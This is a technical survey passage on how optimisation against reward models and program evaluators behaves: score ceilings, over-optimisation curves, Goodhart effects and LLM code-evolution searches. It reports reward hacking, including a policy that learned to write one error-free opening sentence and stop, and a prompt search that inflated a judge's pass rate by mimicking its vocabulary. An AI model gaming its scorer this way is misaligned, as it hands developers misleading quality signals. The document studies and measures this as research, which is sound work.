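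So the loss does not limit the score outside the training data. Whether a climb can continue there involves three separate questions: whether the score has an upper bound, whether a better neighbour usually exists, and whether a higher score means a better response. The first two are easily confused, but they can have different answers. For a positive number $x$ that a search can increase freely, the score $1 - 1/x$ never exceeds 1 but can always improve. The score $x + 2\sin x$ has no upper bound, yet a search that takes small steps gets stuck at its first peak. Answering the third question requires measuring response quality as well as the score.

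### Networks that keep extrapolating

Some networks have no upper bound on their output. Networks are commonly built with the ReLU, a function that returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. A network made of ReLUs and linear maps is piecewise linear, meaning that its input space divides into finitely many regions and the output is a linear function within each.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) show in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that as an input moves away from the origin in almost any direction, a ReLU classifier's confidence in a single class approaches 100%, however little the input resembles the training data. The network has finitely many linear regions, so a straight line from the origin eventually stays in one of them, where each output changes at a constant rate. These rates almost always differ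 between classes, so one class's output eventually exceeds the others by a steadily growing margin.

A reward model has a single output, which need not keep rising. For example, $\max(0, x) - 2\max(0, x-1)$ rises to 1 at $x = 1$ and then falls forever. A piecewise-linear score is linear on each region, so on that region it either has a highest value or rises forever in some direction. The whole score therefore either reaches a maximum or rises at a constant rate without end in at least one direction.

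This behaviour comes from the architecture. Hein and colleagues also analyse radial basis function networks, whose units respond less the further an input is from a stored example. Far from the data, all the outputs of such a network approach zero, so it assigns almost the same probability to every class.

Normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers inside a network to a standard size, can also stop the growth. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) prove that the average output of infinitely wide networks without normalisation grows without limit for certain training data, and that a single normalisation layer anywhere in the network keeps it bounded for any training data. They trained small networks on points from a sine wave, a straight line and a parabola. Outside the range of the data, the outputs of the networks without normalisation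 continued in a straight line, while those of the networks with a normalisation layer soon levelled off.

The result of Hein and colleagues also requires inputs that can grow without limit. Neither pixel values nor text can do this, since pixel values have a fixed range and a language model receives text as a sequence of tokens from a fixed list.

### A ceiling for language reward models

Most current language models normalise their hidden states. One method is root-mean-square normalisation (RMSNorm), which *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) lists among the methods that have become critical to modern AI systems. If a reward model applies RMSNorm just before its final linear map, its score has an upper limit that we can calculate.

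Let the final hidden state be $h$, a list of $d$ numbers. RMSNorm divides each number by the root mean square of the whole list:

$$u_i = \frac{h_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j h_j^2}}$$

The squares of the $u_i$ add up to exactly $d$, so the vector $u$ always has length $\sqrt{d}$, however large $h$ was. The network then multiplies each $u_i$ by a learned gain $g_i$. The final linear map multiplies the result by a weight $w_i$, adds everything up, and may add a constant $b$:

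$$r = b + \sum_i w_i g_i u_i$$

The sum is a dot product of two vectors, so it can't exceed the product of their lengths. This gives

$$r \leq b + \sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (w_i g_i)^2}$$

For example, if $d$ is 4,096, the vector of weights multiplied by their gains has length 0.5, and $b$ is zero, no text can score above 32.

The derivation assumes that the reward model's weights are fixed and that its last step is a linear map applied directly to the normalised state. If developers put a few more ordinary layers between the normalisation and the linear map, the formula changes, but the score is still bounded because a continuous function of bounded inputs is bounded. If the linear map is applied to the hidden state before normalisation, the argument doesn't apply.

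This ceiling is probably far above the scores of ordinary text. If hidden states pointed in random directions, scores in the example would typically lie within about 0.5 of zero, and the ceiling would be 64 times that distance. Real hidden states don't point in random directions, and there may be no text whose hidden state points in exactly the best one. The highest score that text can actually reach could be anywhere between ordinary scores and the ceiling.

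The ceiling depends on where training happens to stop, because the training loss doesn't set it either. Doubling $w$ and $b$ doubles every score, every gap and the ceiling, and it also lowers the loss if the model already ranks all the training pairs correctly. Ziomek and colleagues prove something similar for networks with layer normalisation. Some of these networks can fit the training data equally well with many different weights, and no single bound holds for all of those weights. Doubling every score does not change the rankings, however, so the peaks stay in the same places.

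Developers sometimes try to control the size of the scores during training. Hong, Lee and colleagues (*On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, 2025) found that Bradley–Terry training makes the sizes of hidden states vary too much, and added a penalty that pulls the sum of the scores in each training batch towards zero. *BaseReward* (2025) tested a similar penalty on the sum of each pair's scores but left it out of its default settings. Such a penalty mainly fixes the offset of the scores. It does not by itself limit the gap between them, because scores of 100 and −100 also add up to zero.

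### How long a strict climb can last

If responses have a maximum length, only finitely many are possible. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a limit of 1,000 tokens per response, there are about $10^{5000}$. One of them has the highest score, and a search that accepts only improvements can't visit the same response twice, so it must eventually stop.

A limit of $10^{5000}$ steps is useless in practice, but the finite precision of computed scores gives a much tighter one. A score stored as a 16-bit number has at most 65,536 possible values, so a strict climb takes at most 65,535 steps. This rules out the exponentially long paths described earlier, although each step may still take a huge number of trials to find.

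Whether a climb usually stops long before the maximum depends on the number of local optima. A literature search found no study that counts them in a reward model for text. Checking whether one text is a local optimum is feasible. A 200-token reply has about 20 million neighbours that differ in one token, and scoring them all at 1,000 a second would take under six hours. Repeating this at every step of many climbs would take far more computation. If a language model proposes the changes, developers can only sample a text's neighbours, as described earlier.

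On a house-of-cards landscape with this many neighbours, one text in 20 million would be a peak. Even so, by the formula given earlier, a random adaptive walk from a random text would stop after only about 17 steps. Climbs that regularly went much further would show that similar texts have similar scores.

Some evidence suggests that reward models often give very different scores to similar responses. *reWordBench* (2025) changes responses in ways that preserve their meaning or their correct ranking. In one example, changing a few words drastically altered the scores from a leading reward model and reversed its preference. Under some changes, reward models ranked pairs correctly less than half the time. Training them to give paraphrases similar scores roughly halved the loss of accuracy on one difficult set of questions. These results show that reward landscapes can be rough, but not that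 they have many peaks, because a sharp difference between two neighbouring responses shows only that the lower-scoring one is not a peak.

### High regions in process reward models

The closest thing to a map of a reward landscape comes from process reward models, which score each step of a chain of reasoning. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested three of these models that score solutions to maths problems. The scores run from 0 to 1, so the maximum is known in advance.

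Tiwari and colleagues first took solutions with faulty reasoning and searched for extra text that would raise their scores. On the smallest model, the average score rose from 0.24 to 0.95, and the same text worked almost as well on problems the search had not used. This direct search largely failed on the two larger models. On one of them, the best score it found was lower than the score without added text.

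Tiwari and colleagues then changed the added text slightly and plotted the score around it. The score mostly stayed high after small changes, which they interpret as a sign of wide peaks. On the smallest model, the volume under this surface was about twice as large as around random text. But the volume depends on height as well as width, so a high point tends to have a larger volume even if its peak is no wider. The plots also leave out some directions, and a better neighbour could exist in one of them.

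In a second experiment, Tiwari and colleagues used two of the process reward models to train a small language model on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for school students. With one scorer, the average score rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while the share of correct answers never exceeded about 4%. With the other, the score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The language model had learned to write the same opening sentence every time, saying that it would solve the problem, and then stop. This output scored well because the scorer penalized only errors, and the sentence contained none.

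In this second case, the climb ended because the score had reached its maximum, so the score could no longer push the language model away from its empty answer. The first case is harder to interpret. The model was small and could hardly solve these problems to begin with, so its accuracy might have stayed low under any scorer. Rephrasing its solutions without changing the mathematics removed 43% of the gain in score, so much of the climb came from wording alone.

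### When the slope is too gentle to follow

Developers often use a reward model to train a language model by policy gradient. This method samples responses from the language model, called the policy, and adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. The search therefore moves through the policy's parameters instead of from one text to the next, and it depends on the size of the score differences as well as their order.

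Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that training is slow if the reward model gives similar scores to the responses that the policy is likely to write. The time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to

$$V^{-1/3}$$

where $V$ is the variance of the scores across the policy's responses, averaged over prompts. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is ten times as long.

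An accurate reward model can still have this problem, because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose three responses deserve scores of 1, 2 and 3, and a reward model gives them 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02. It ranks them perfectly, but the variance of its scores is 10,000 times smaller than it should be. Multiplying all its scores by 100 would restore the variance, so Razin and colleagues put the reward models on a common scale before comparing them.

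In the main experiment, a strong existing reward model stood in for true human preferences, so its score counted as the true score. The experiment compared a perfectly accurate copy of this model, with the scores squeezed together, with five ordinary reward models trained on the original's rankings. The copy's scores had a variance of 0.11. The ordinary model with the highest variance, 0.63, ranked only 66% of pairs of the policy's own responses correctly, yet training with it raised the true score significantly faster than training with the copy. For the first couple of passes through the data, an ordinary model even worked better than training on the true score directly, although this advantage can disappear or reverse with longer training.

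After one pass, variance correlated at 0.98 with the gain in the score used for training and at 0.83 with the gain in the true score. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, one of which was built to have low variance, so the exact figures mean little. The theorem and the direct comparison are stronger evidence.

The same reward model can create a steep landscape for one policy and a flat one for another, because the policies produce different responses. When Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models, the best reward model depended on the language model being trained. The difficulty of raising the score depends on the policy as well as the reward model, much as it depends on the mutation operator in evolution.

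A search that uses only the order of the scores doesn't have this problem. A hill climber accepts a gain of 0.01 as readily as a gain of 1, and best-of-n sampling picks the same output from the squeezed scores as from the original ones. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n.

### What happens when developers bound the reward

Policy gradient's sensitivity to the size of the differences can also be useful, because developers can flatten the score where they don't trust it. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, replace the raw score $r$ with

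$$\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$$

where $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the score of a reference response to the same prompt. By the Bradley–Terry formula, this is the probability that a person would prefer the new response to the reference. It always lies between 0 and 1. A response that is level with the reference gains 0.23 from one more point of raw score, but one that is already five points ahead gains only 0.004. The climb is fast at first and then has diminishing returns with a fixed ceiling.

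The reshaping keeps the responses to a prompt in the same order, so a hill climber finds the same peaks as before, until rounding makes different rewards equal. In the standard 16-bit format, every lead above about 8.3 points rounds to a reward of exactly 1, which turns the top of the landscape into a plateau. The flattening affects policy gradient at much smaller leads. Training usually also penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point, and this penalty can outweigh the remaining gains once they are small enough.

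Fu and colleagues trained a small language model for one pass through the data and had another language model compare its responses from before and after. Adjusted for length, the later responses won 0.1% of comparisons when training used the raw score, 71% when it used the reshaped score, and 67% when it used the score rescaled by the lowest and highest values seen so far.

Cutting off scores that were too far from their running average didn't help. It gave 0%, presumably because the average rises with the policy's scores and raises the limit too. The position of the curve's steep part also matters. A version that started almost flat and rose later gave worse results early in training, as the theorem on variance would suggest, and the policy still learned to exploit the reward model's errors later.

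The comparison between 0.1% and 71% makes the benefit look larger than it is for a developer who monitors training. Fu and colleagues report that reshaping did little to improve the best policy found during training. It mostly kept the policy good for longer, which gave developers more time to stop training. On one of the four language models they tested, training with the raw score didn't collapse, and the benefit of reshaping was less clear.

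## What happens to true quality while a proxy score climbs

A proxy score and the true quality it stands for form two landscapes over the same candidates. Each candidate has the same neighbours in both landscapes, but its height can differ. The search selects steps by proxy score alone, so whether a longer climb helps depends on how many of those steps also raise true quality, how many lower it, and the order in which they come.

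### Useful digits and artefacts

Suppose each candidate is a string of 100 binary digits. Sixty digits represent quality, and each one set to 1 adds 1 point to both the proxy score and the true score. The other 40 represent artefacts, such as padding or flattery, and each one set to 1 adds half a point to the proxy score but takes 1 point off the true score. A string with half of each kind set to 1 has a proxy score of 40 and a true score of 10.

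Steepest ascent switches on the 30 missing quality digits first, because they raise the proxy most. After 30 steps, the proxy is 70 and the true score is 40. Only artefacts are left to add, so the next 20 steps raise the proxy to 80 and lower the true score to 20. Steepest ascent evaluates 100 neighbours at each of the 50 steps, or 5,000 evaluations. The highest possible true score is 60, but reaching it requires removing artefacts, and each removal lowers the proxy.

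The turn is hard to detect from the proxy curve. The proxy's gain per step drops from 1 to 0.5 at that point, but it would drop the same way if the remaining useful changes were just smaller.

With the same 5,000 evaluations, best-of-n sampling reaches a proxy of about 55 and a true score of about 19. These figures treat both scores as normally distributed. For that case, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, give the number of true points that each extra proxy point brings at high scores:

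$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}$$

Here $a$ is the variance of the true score, $b$ is the variance of the error (proxy minus true score), and $c$ is their covariance. In the example these are 25, 22.5 and −15, so the slope is 0.57. The best of 5,000 strings scores about 15.4 points above average on the proxy, so its true score is about 8.8 points above average.

More draws raise the winner's true score only up to a point, although the normal approximation implies that they always help. The score peaks at about 24, after around $10^{17}$ draws, and then falls towards 20, the true score of the string with the highest proxy. Sampling never gets close to the 40 that the climb passes through, because it can't add the quality digits before the artefacts.

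### When getting stuck helps

Suppose interactions between the digits make the proxy rugged enough to stop the climb after 25 steps, all of them on quality digits. The proxy ends at 65 instead of the full climb's 80, but the true score ends at 35 instead of 20. Ruggedness can therefore limit over-optimisation, the loss of true quality from pushing a proxy too far. It works like early stopping, except that nobody chooses the stopping point. But a climb that gets stuck before its tenth step ends with a lower true score than the full climb.

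Whether getting stuck helps also depends on how the search chooses its steps. If it picks randomly among improvements, 60% of its steps add a quality digit and 40% add an artefact, so the true score rises by 0.2 per step on average. The true score is 15 after 25 steps and 20 at the end, so getting stuck partway leaves it lower. A selection-weighted walk, which favours larger gains, peaks at a true score of about 23 after 40 steps.

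Methods for escaping local optima remove this protection. A language model that rewrites several parts of a text at once may get past the point where single changes stall, and then add artefacts. Restarting has a similar effect if the search keeps the result with the highest proxy score. If one climb stopped at 65 and another reached 80, the search keeps the second, even though its true score is lower.

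The true score can also fall while the proxy is stalled. Suppose the true score also counts the ones among 20 digits that the proxy ignores, and all 20 start as ones. A search that accepts ties will flip these digits at random until about half are zeros, which lowers the true score by about 10 points. A search that accepts only improvements in the proxy will leave them unchanged.

### When the artefacts come first

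Early stopping helps in the first example because the useful changes also raise the proxy the most. If each artefact instead adds 2 points to the proxy, steepest ascent adds all the artefacts before it changes any of the quality digits.

| Steps | Proxy, artefacts worth 0.5 | True score | Proxy, artefacts worth 2 | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 10 | 70 | 10 |
| 20 | 60 | 30 | 110 | −10 |
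| 25 | 65 | 35 | 115 | −5 |
| 30 | 70 | 40 | 120 | 0 |
| 40 | 75 | 30 | 130 | 10 |
| 50 | 80 | 20 | 140 | 20 |

Both climbs end at the same string, but in the second, the true score stays at or below its starting value for the first 40 steps. Stopping that climb after 25 steps leaves a worse string than not searching, while finishing it gives the best result. Best-of-5,000 also lowers quality slightly here, to a true score of about 7.5. A developer who stops early is therefore assuming that the proxy rewards real quality more strongly than artefacts, at least at first.

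### The curves for reward models

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) provides the standard measurements of over-optimisation. Collecting human judgements throughout optimisation was too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the gold model's labels for pairs of responses. They then optimised against each proxy and recorded the gold score.

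They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, which describes how far a policy's response probabilities have moved from their starting point. It is the average, over the new policy's responses, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each response has become. For best-of-n it is at most $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 for 1,000 draws and 10 for 60,000. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed two curves:

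$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

RL stands for reinforcement learning, here a policy-gradient method. In both formulas, $\alpha$ sets the initial gain and $\beta$ the later loss, and their values depend on the method and the reward model. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. If the peak came at 150 draws, the whole gain would be lost by about 26 million draws. The RL curve falls more gently after its peak and returns to its starting value at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence.

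Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller $\beta$, so they lost less quality under strong optimisation. A penalty on KL divergence stopped the RL climb earlier but did not raise the gold score at a given divergence, so it too acted like early stopping.

If the proxy were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, a higher proxy score would always mean a higher gold score on average, so such noise can't explain the decline. Gao and colleagues suspect the cause is features that stop being reliable signs of quality outside the training data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the reward model learns to favour length. Selecting for length then improves answers early in the climb but later makes them far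 too long.

These experiments used GPT-3 models and a reward model in place of human judges, so we can infer little about current systems from the constants. However, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the RL formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model, with GPT-4 as the judge of quality.

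More recent work explains how the best stopping point depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simple model the true gain can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true scores, $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise the limit. More data raises it very slowly. With $p = 1$, the data limit is 3.9σ for 1,000 comparisons and 5.4σ for a million.

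In the model, each response's true score is independent of the others, as in a house-of-cards landscape, so comparisons give no information about responses outside the data. Real reward models generalise between similar responses, so the limit may be too strict. Even so, Aouad and colleagues report that the square-root law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters.

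### Retraining the reward model during the climb

Developers can also change the proxy landscape during the search. They collect new comparisons of the policy's latest responses, retrain the reward model and optimise again. If the retrained model detects artefacts, steps that add them no longer raise the proxy score.

Gao and colleagues used their RL formula to predict the benefit of using more rounds. If $k$ rounds each cover an equal part of the distance $d$, and the constants stay the same, the final gold score is $\beta d \ln k$ higher than with one round. Going from one round to two adds $0.69\,\beta d$, but going from three to four adds only $0.29\,\beta d$.

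Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four such rounds with a small language model in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, again using a larger reward model in place of people. In the first round, the gold score fell sharply below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. After four rounds, each starting from the original policy, the gold score stayed positive even at high divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round, but for most methods the gains flattened after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained.

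The flattening resembles Gao and colleagues' prediction but only weakly supports the formula. The prediction assumes that each round continues from where the last one stopped, whereas the most reliable method in Wolf and colleagues' experiments restarted from the original policy each round. That method also trained each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far, which worked better than using only the newest ones.

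Policies that continued from the latest policy over-optimised in the first two rounds and did not recover, with an average gold score no higher than zero in the third and fourth. In the 100-digit example, recovery would be easy, because a corrected proxy would reward the removal of every artefact. But a real policy can generate only outputs that it still gives a reasonable probability, and Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to the loss of variety during long optimisation. The new proxy's landscape may have an uphill path that the policy hardly ever samples.

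Retraining also depends on the new comparisons exposing the errors. Wang and colleagues warn that a policy and its evaluator can develop shared blind spots as they adapt to each other. The simulations can't test whether human judges would miss the same errors in every round, because the gold model is correct by definition.

### Reach, path and budget

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, tests whether a method that can change a policy only slightly is safer than one that can change it completely. The test uses a model small enough to calculate exactly, with five possible outputs and two faulty proxies.

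| Output | Starting probability | True score | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A overrates two rare outputs, d and e. Proxy B overrates the most common one, a. The average true score starts at 0.31.

Under proxy A, best-of-n first selects the good output c and then, with more draws, the overrated ones. The true score peaks at 0.68 with eight draws, falls to 0.29 with 100, and approaches 0.10 with thousands. Flexible optimisation can give the outputs any probabilities, subject to a gradually weakening penalty for moving away from the start. Its true score rises to 0.67 and then falls to 0.40. Bounded optimisation can shift the probabilities in only one fixed direction and by a limited amount. Its true score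 ends at 0.60 because it can't put all the probability on e.

Under proxy B, the same bound does not protect true quality because the overrated output is already common. Bounded optimisation ends with a true score of 0.04 and a proxy score of 0.87. Best-of-n and flexible optimisation lose quality from the start. Drawing two outputs instead of one lowers the true score from 0.31 to 0.18, so stopping early cannot improve on the starting point.

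Wahi distinguishes what a method can reach from the path it takes and the budget it uses. Flexible optimisation could in principle put all its probability on e, the worst case under proxy A, but its path ends well short of that. Best-of-n puts almost all its probability on e because it can make thousands of draws, though you could not predict this from its result after eight.

Distance is also an unreliable measure of risk. In another of Wahi's examples, a method that can move only to a KL divergence of 0.013 can produce a larger overestimate than one that can move to 0.28, because the smaller movement is towards the overrated output. Similarly, a search that gets stuck near its starting point on a rugged landscape is safe only from errors that lie further away.

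The five outputs are a toy model, and the bounded method only loosely resembles changing a prompt. But Wahi also describes a working system in which a search over prompts raised a judge's pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt copied the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the system became no more precise at identifying defects.

### Errors with heavy tails

In all these examples, the search either improves true quality or trades it for a higher score. The proxy can also rise without limit while true quality stays at its starting average. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that this can happen when the proxy's errors have a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of an error falls more slowly than any exponential as the size of the error grows. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once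 it becomes a target.

Suppose the proxy is the true score plus an independent error, and true scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The table gives the average true score of candidates with a given proxy score. In one column the error has the same distribution as the true scores, and in the other the error exceeds $x$ with probability $x^{-3}$ for $x$ above 1.

| Proxy score | True score, normal error | True score, heavy-tailed error |
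|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.04 |

With normally distributed errors, a score of 10 most likely combines a true score of 5 with an error of 5, because an extreme value of either is very rare. With heavy-tailed errors, a single huge error is a far more likely explanation, so selecting for high scores selects almost entirely for error.

A penalty on KL divergence doesn't prevent this. In the heavy-tailed case, errors above 10,000 occur once in $10^{12}$ responses. A policy that produces them once in 1,000 responses raises its average proxy score by about 15, but its KL divergence is 0.02, a tenth of best-of-2's. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed proxy, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small divergence. Training might not find such a policy, but the penalty does little to prevent it.

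If the errors are independent of the true score and have light tails, optimisation raises the true score, without limit if the true score is unbounded. Kwa and colleagues therefore examined the tails of two open reward models. Scores for 16,000 responses from a language model looked roughly normal. Scores for random text were less clear, but still consistent with a light tail. A direct search for high-scoring text found only modest gains. If 1% of responses had been the best text it found, the average score would have risen by about 0.02, a very small gain for a KL divergence of 13.

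This evidence is reassuring but limited, because the tests covered the tail of the whole score rather than of the error alone, and a better search might have found higher scores. The scores of a reward model with a maximum score can't strictly have a heavy tail, but they can still look heavy-tailed over the range that a search reaches.

Light-tailed errors also don't rule out the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the decline occurs because the errors depend on the true score. They give an example where all the errors are light-tailed and average zero, but the proxy is exact for very good and very bad responses and noisy for mediocre ones. The noise is wide enough that the highest proxy scores come almost entirely from mediocre responses, so the average true score stays mediocre however high the proxy rises.

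When a proxy's error depends on true quality, the usual effect of the error's tail can reverse, so that a lighter tail does more harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, where over-optimising is useless, from a strong form, where it does harm, and link the difference to the tail of the error. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example of the strong form in which low-quality candidates tend to have large errors. The true score averages 1 overall and can't fall below 0. If the chance of an error above $x$ falls as $x^{-3}$, candidates with proxy scores above a high threshold $m$ have an average true score of about $1/m^3$. With a lighter tail of $x^{-5}$, extreme errors are rarer, but the average true score falls faster, as about $1/m^5$.

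## Program evaluators: where score gains come from and when they stop

The design of a program evaluator largely determines the shape of the fitness landscape, because it determines which programs tie, which edits count as improvements and how high the score can go.

### How the scoring rule shapes the climb

Suppose a program fails ten tests. Each edit has a 1 in 50 chance of fixing any particular test, independently of the others, and never breaks a test that already passes. The table shows how many edits a search needs on average before all ten tests pass, if it keeps only edits that raise the score.

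| What the evaluator returns | Benchmark it resembles | Average number of edits |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tests passed | OneMax | 145 |
| Number passed before the first failure | LeadingOnes | 460 |
| "Pass" if all ten pass, otherwise "fail" | Needle | $10^{17}$ |

The pass-or-fail evaluator gives every faulty program the same score, so a single edit has to fix all ten test failures to raise it. The last figure is too pessimistic for a language model, which may fix several failures by correcting one shared cause. But the order of the rows should hold for most searches.

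A continuous measure such as running time creates a slope in the fitness landscape, because every millisecond saved raises the score until the savings are smaller than the variation between runs of the same program. An evaluator that rewards speed must also check that the output is correct. This check creates cliffs next to the slope, because a faster program with incorrect output scores zero.

If the check accepts some wrong programs, the landscape gains high peaks at programs that don't do the task. For example, a "sorting" program that returns its input unchanged is extremely fast, and it passes if every test list is already sorted.

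### What the edits contribute

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) studies where score gains come from by recording 121 searches in a dataset called EvoTrace. Each search used OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve, GEPA or EvoX. OpenEvolve is an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's successor to FunSearch. Six of the 16 tasks were mathematical, such as packing circles into a square, and ten came from AtCoder programming contests. Each search ran for 100 iterations, with one of five language models writing the edits.

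The winning program was typically only six edits away from the starting program on the mathematical tasks and four on the contest problems. Most of the budget went to branches that contributed nothing to the winner. The best score typically stopped improving about three quarters of the way through the search on the mathematical tasks and halfway through on the contest problems.

A line of ancestors this short doesn't show that gains built on one another. On a house-of-cards landscape, a search that always edited its best program so far would set about four new records in a hundred edits, so its winner would also be about four edits from the start.

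Pelleriti and colleagues also took the prompts that had produced 36 record-setting programs and reran each one ten times. The reruns almost never reproduced the same program, but they typically reached 76% of its score. Some of that score may have come from the parent program, which was in the prompt. In one example, the reruns reached 96% of the original score by reverting to the parent.

In a typical run, about 30% of the lines that edits added matched lines deleted earlier in the same lineage, usually about five iterations before. In one search, edits repeatedly deleted and restored the same cooling rate, 0.99992. The main text calls the matching lines identical, but according to the appendix, the count also includes lines that differ only in numbers, comments or spacing, so exact repeats may be less common.

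The share of repeated lines rose during 118 of the 121 runs. Some rise is expected because the stock of deleted lines grows as a search continues. Still, the result shows that language models repeat themselves even when a score guides the search, as they do without selection. How the model made its changes also mattered on one contest problem, where lines that brought back a deleted line with different numbers made up 20% of changed code when a model edited the existing file, but 2% when it rewrote the whole program.

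### How much of the gain is tuning

Another language model sorted the edits into nine overlapping categories, and its labels mostly agreed with a human check of 200 edits. Changes to numerical constants were the most common. Edits that replaced the main algorithm had about 1.5 times the usual odds of raising the score, and edits that added or removed an external library had 3.6 times the usual odds. The library estimate is the least certain because it is based on only 104 edits, and the model's labels for that category were unreliable in the human check. Changing constants helped too, since these edits were about a third more common among record-setting edits than among all edits.

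A numerical optimiser can often tune constants more efficiently than a language model. Pelleriti and colleagues tuned the constants of 36 programs taken from the middle of searches. They used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to choose the next values to test. Tuning improved 22 of the programs, with only 24 evaluations per program.

Of these programs, 15 were compared after tuning with the final score of the search that produced them, and 13 matched or beat it. One search tried to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three points was as large as possible. It ended at 0.521, but tuning one of its intermediate programs gave 0.886.

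Many late gains on mathematical tasks therefore seem to come from adjusting constants, which the language model does inefficiently. But tuning doesn't account for all the gains, because the search had already built the programs that the optimiser tuned. Fifteen programs are also a small sample, and 13 successes out of 15 would be unsurprising for any true success rate between 60% and 98%.

### Starting afresh or building on earlier programs

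If gains accumulate, a search that builds on its earlier programs should beat one that starts afresh each time. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods on nine mathematical problems. Independent sampling draws n programs separately from a language model and keeps the best. Sequential sampling generates 20 programs, puts three that ran successfully into the prompt for the next 20, and repeats this for ten generations before starting again.

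Each method had a budget of $20 per problem and the same minimal instructions. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. The table separates ties from wins and compares the two simple methods with each other.

| Comparison | Better | Equal | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling against ShinkaEvolve | 2 | 2 | 5 |
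| Sequential sampling against ShinkaEvolve | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Sequential sampling against independent sampling | 4 | 3 | 2 |

A bias against ShinkaEvolve is unlikely, because Gideoni did part of the work as an intern at Sakana AI, which developed it, and its lead developer helped with the runs. But ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so luck could have changed several of these results. The instructions also matter. On circle packing, ShinkaEvolve matched the best packing in its developers' paper in all three runs with their expert hints, but in only one of three without them.

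These results show that ShinkaEvolve's extra components add little at this budget. They are much weaker evidence against stepwise search, because sequential sampling also builds on earlier programs, and it did somewhat better than independent sampling. The difference was larger in machine-learning competitions, where sequential sampling matched or beat AIDE, a system that searches a tree of programs, in six of ten competitions and independent sampling did so in two.

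But sequential sampling doesn't test the value of selection, because it picks the three programs at random from those that ran, whatever their scores. Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026) tested it more directly in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*. Their method asks a language model for 64 or 512 edits to the best program so far, keeps the best result if it is no worse than that program, and repeats. They compared it with repeated sampling, which edits the starting program every time, and gave both methods the same number of attempts.

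On circle packing, only the versions that kept the best program reached the top score. On a problem about sums and differences of sets, the versions did not differ significantly, and the best score appeared in the second round. On Erdős's minimum-overlap problem, keeping the best program gave the best single result, although repeated sampling also did well on average. Gains therefore clearly accumulated on one problem and perhaps on another. Beck and colleagues used a different language model for each problem, so the differences between problems could come from the models as well as the landscapes.

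The circle-packing score was also the best among published methods, but it beat the previous record by only about three parts in a billion. A search can therefore keep setting records on this problem long after the gains have stopped mattering.

Other comparisons are also mixed. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) evolved programs that divide a mobile network's capacity between services. With 64 attempts per run, evolution kept improving, while repeated prompting gained little after the first few attempts. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) reports that independent sampling can often match evolution with a fraction of the tokens. Counting tokens favours independent sampling because evolution's prompts are longer, since they contain earlier programs.

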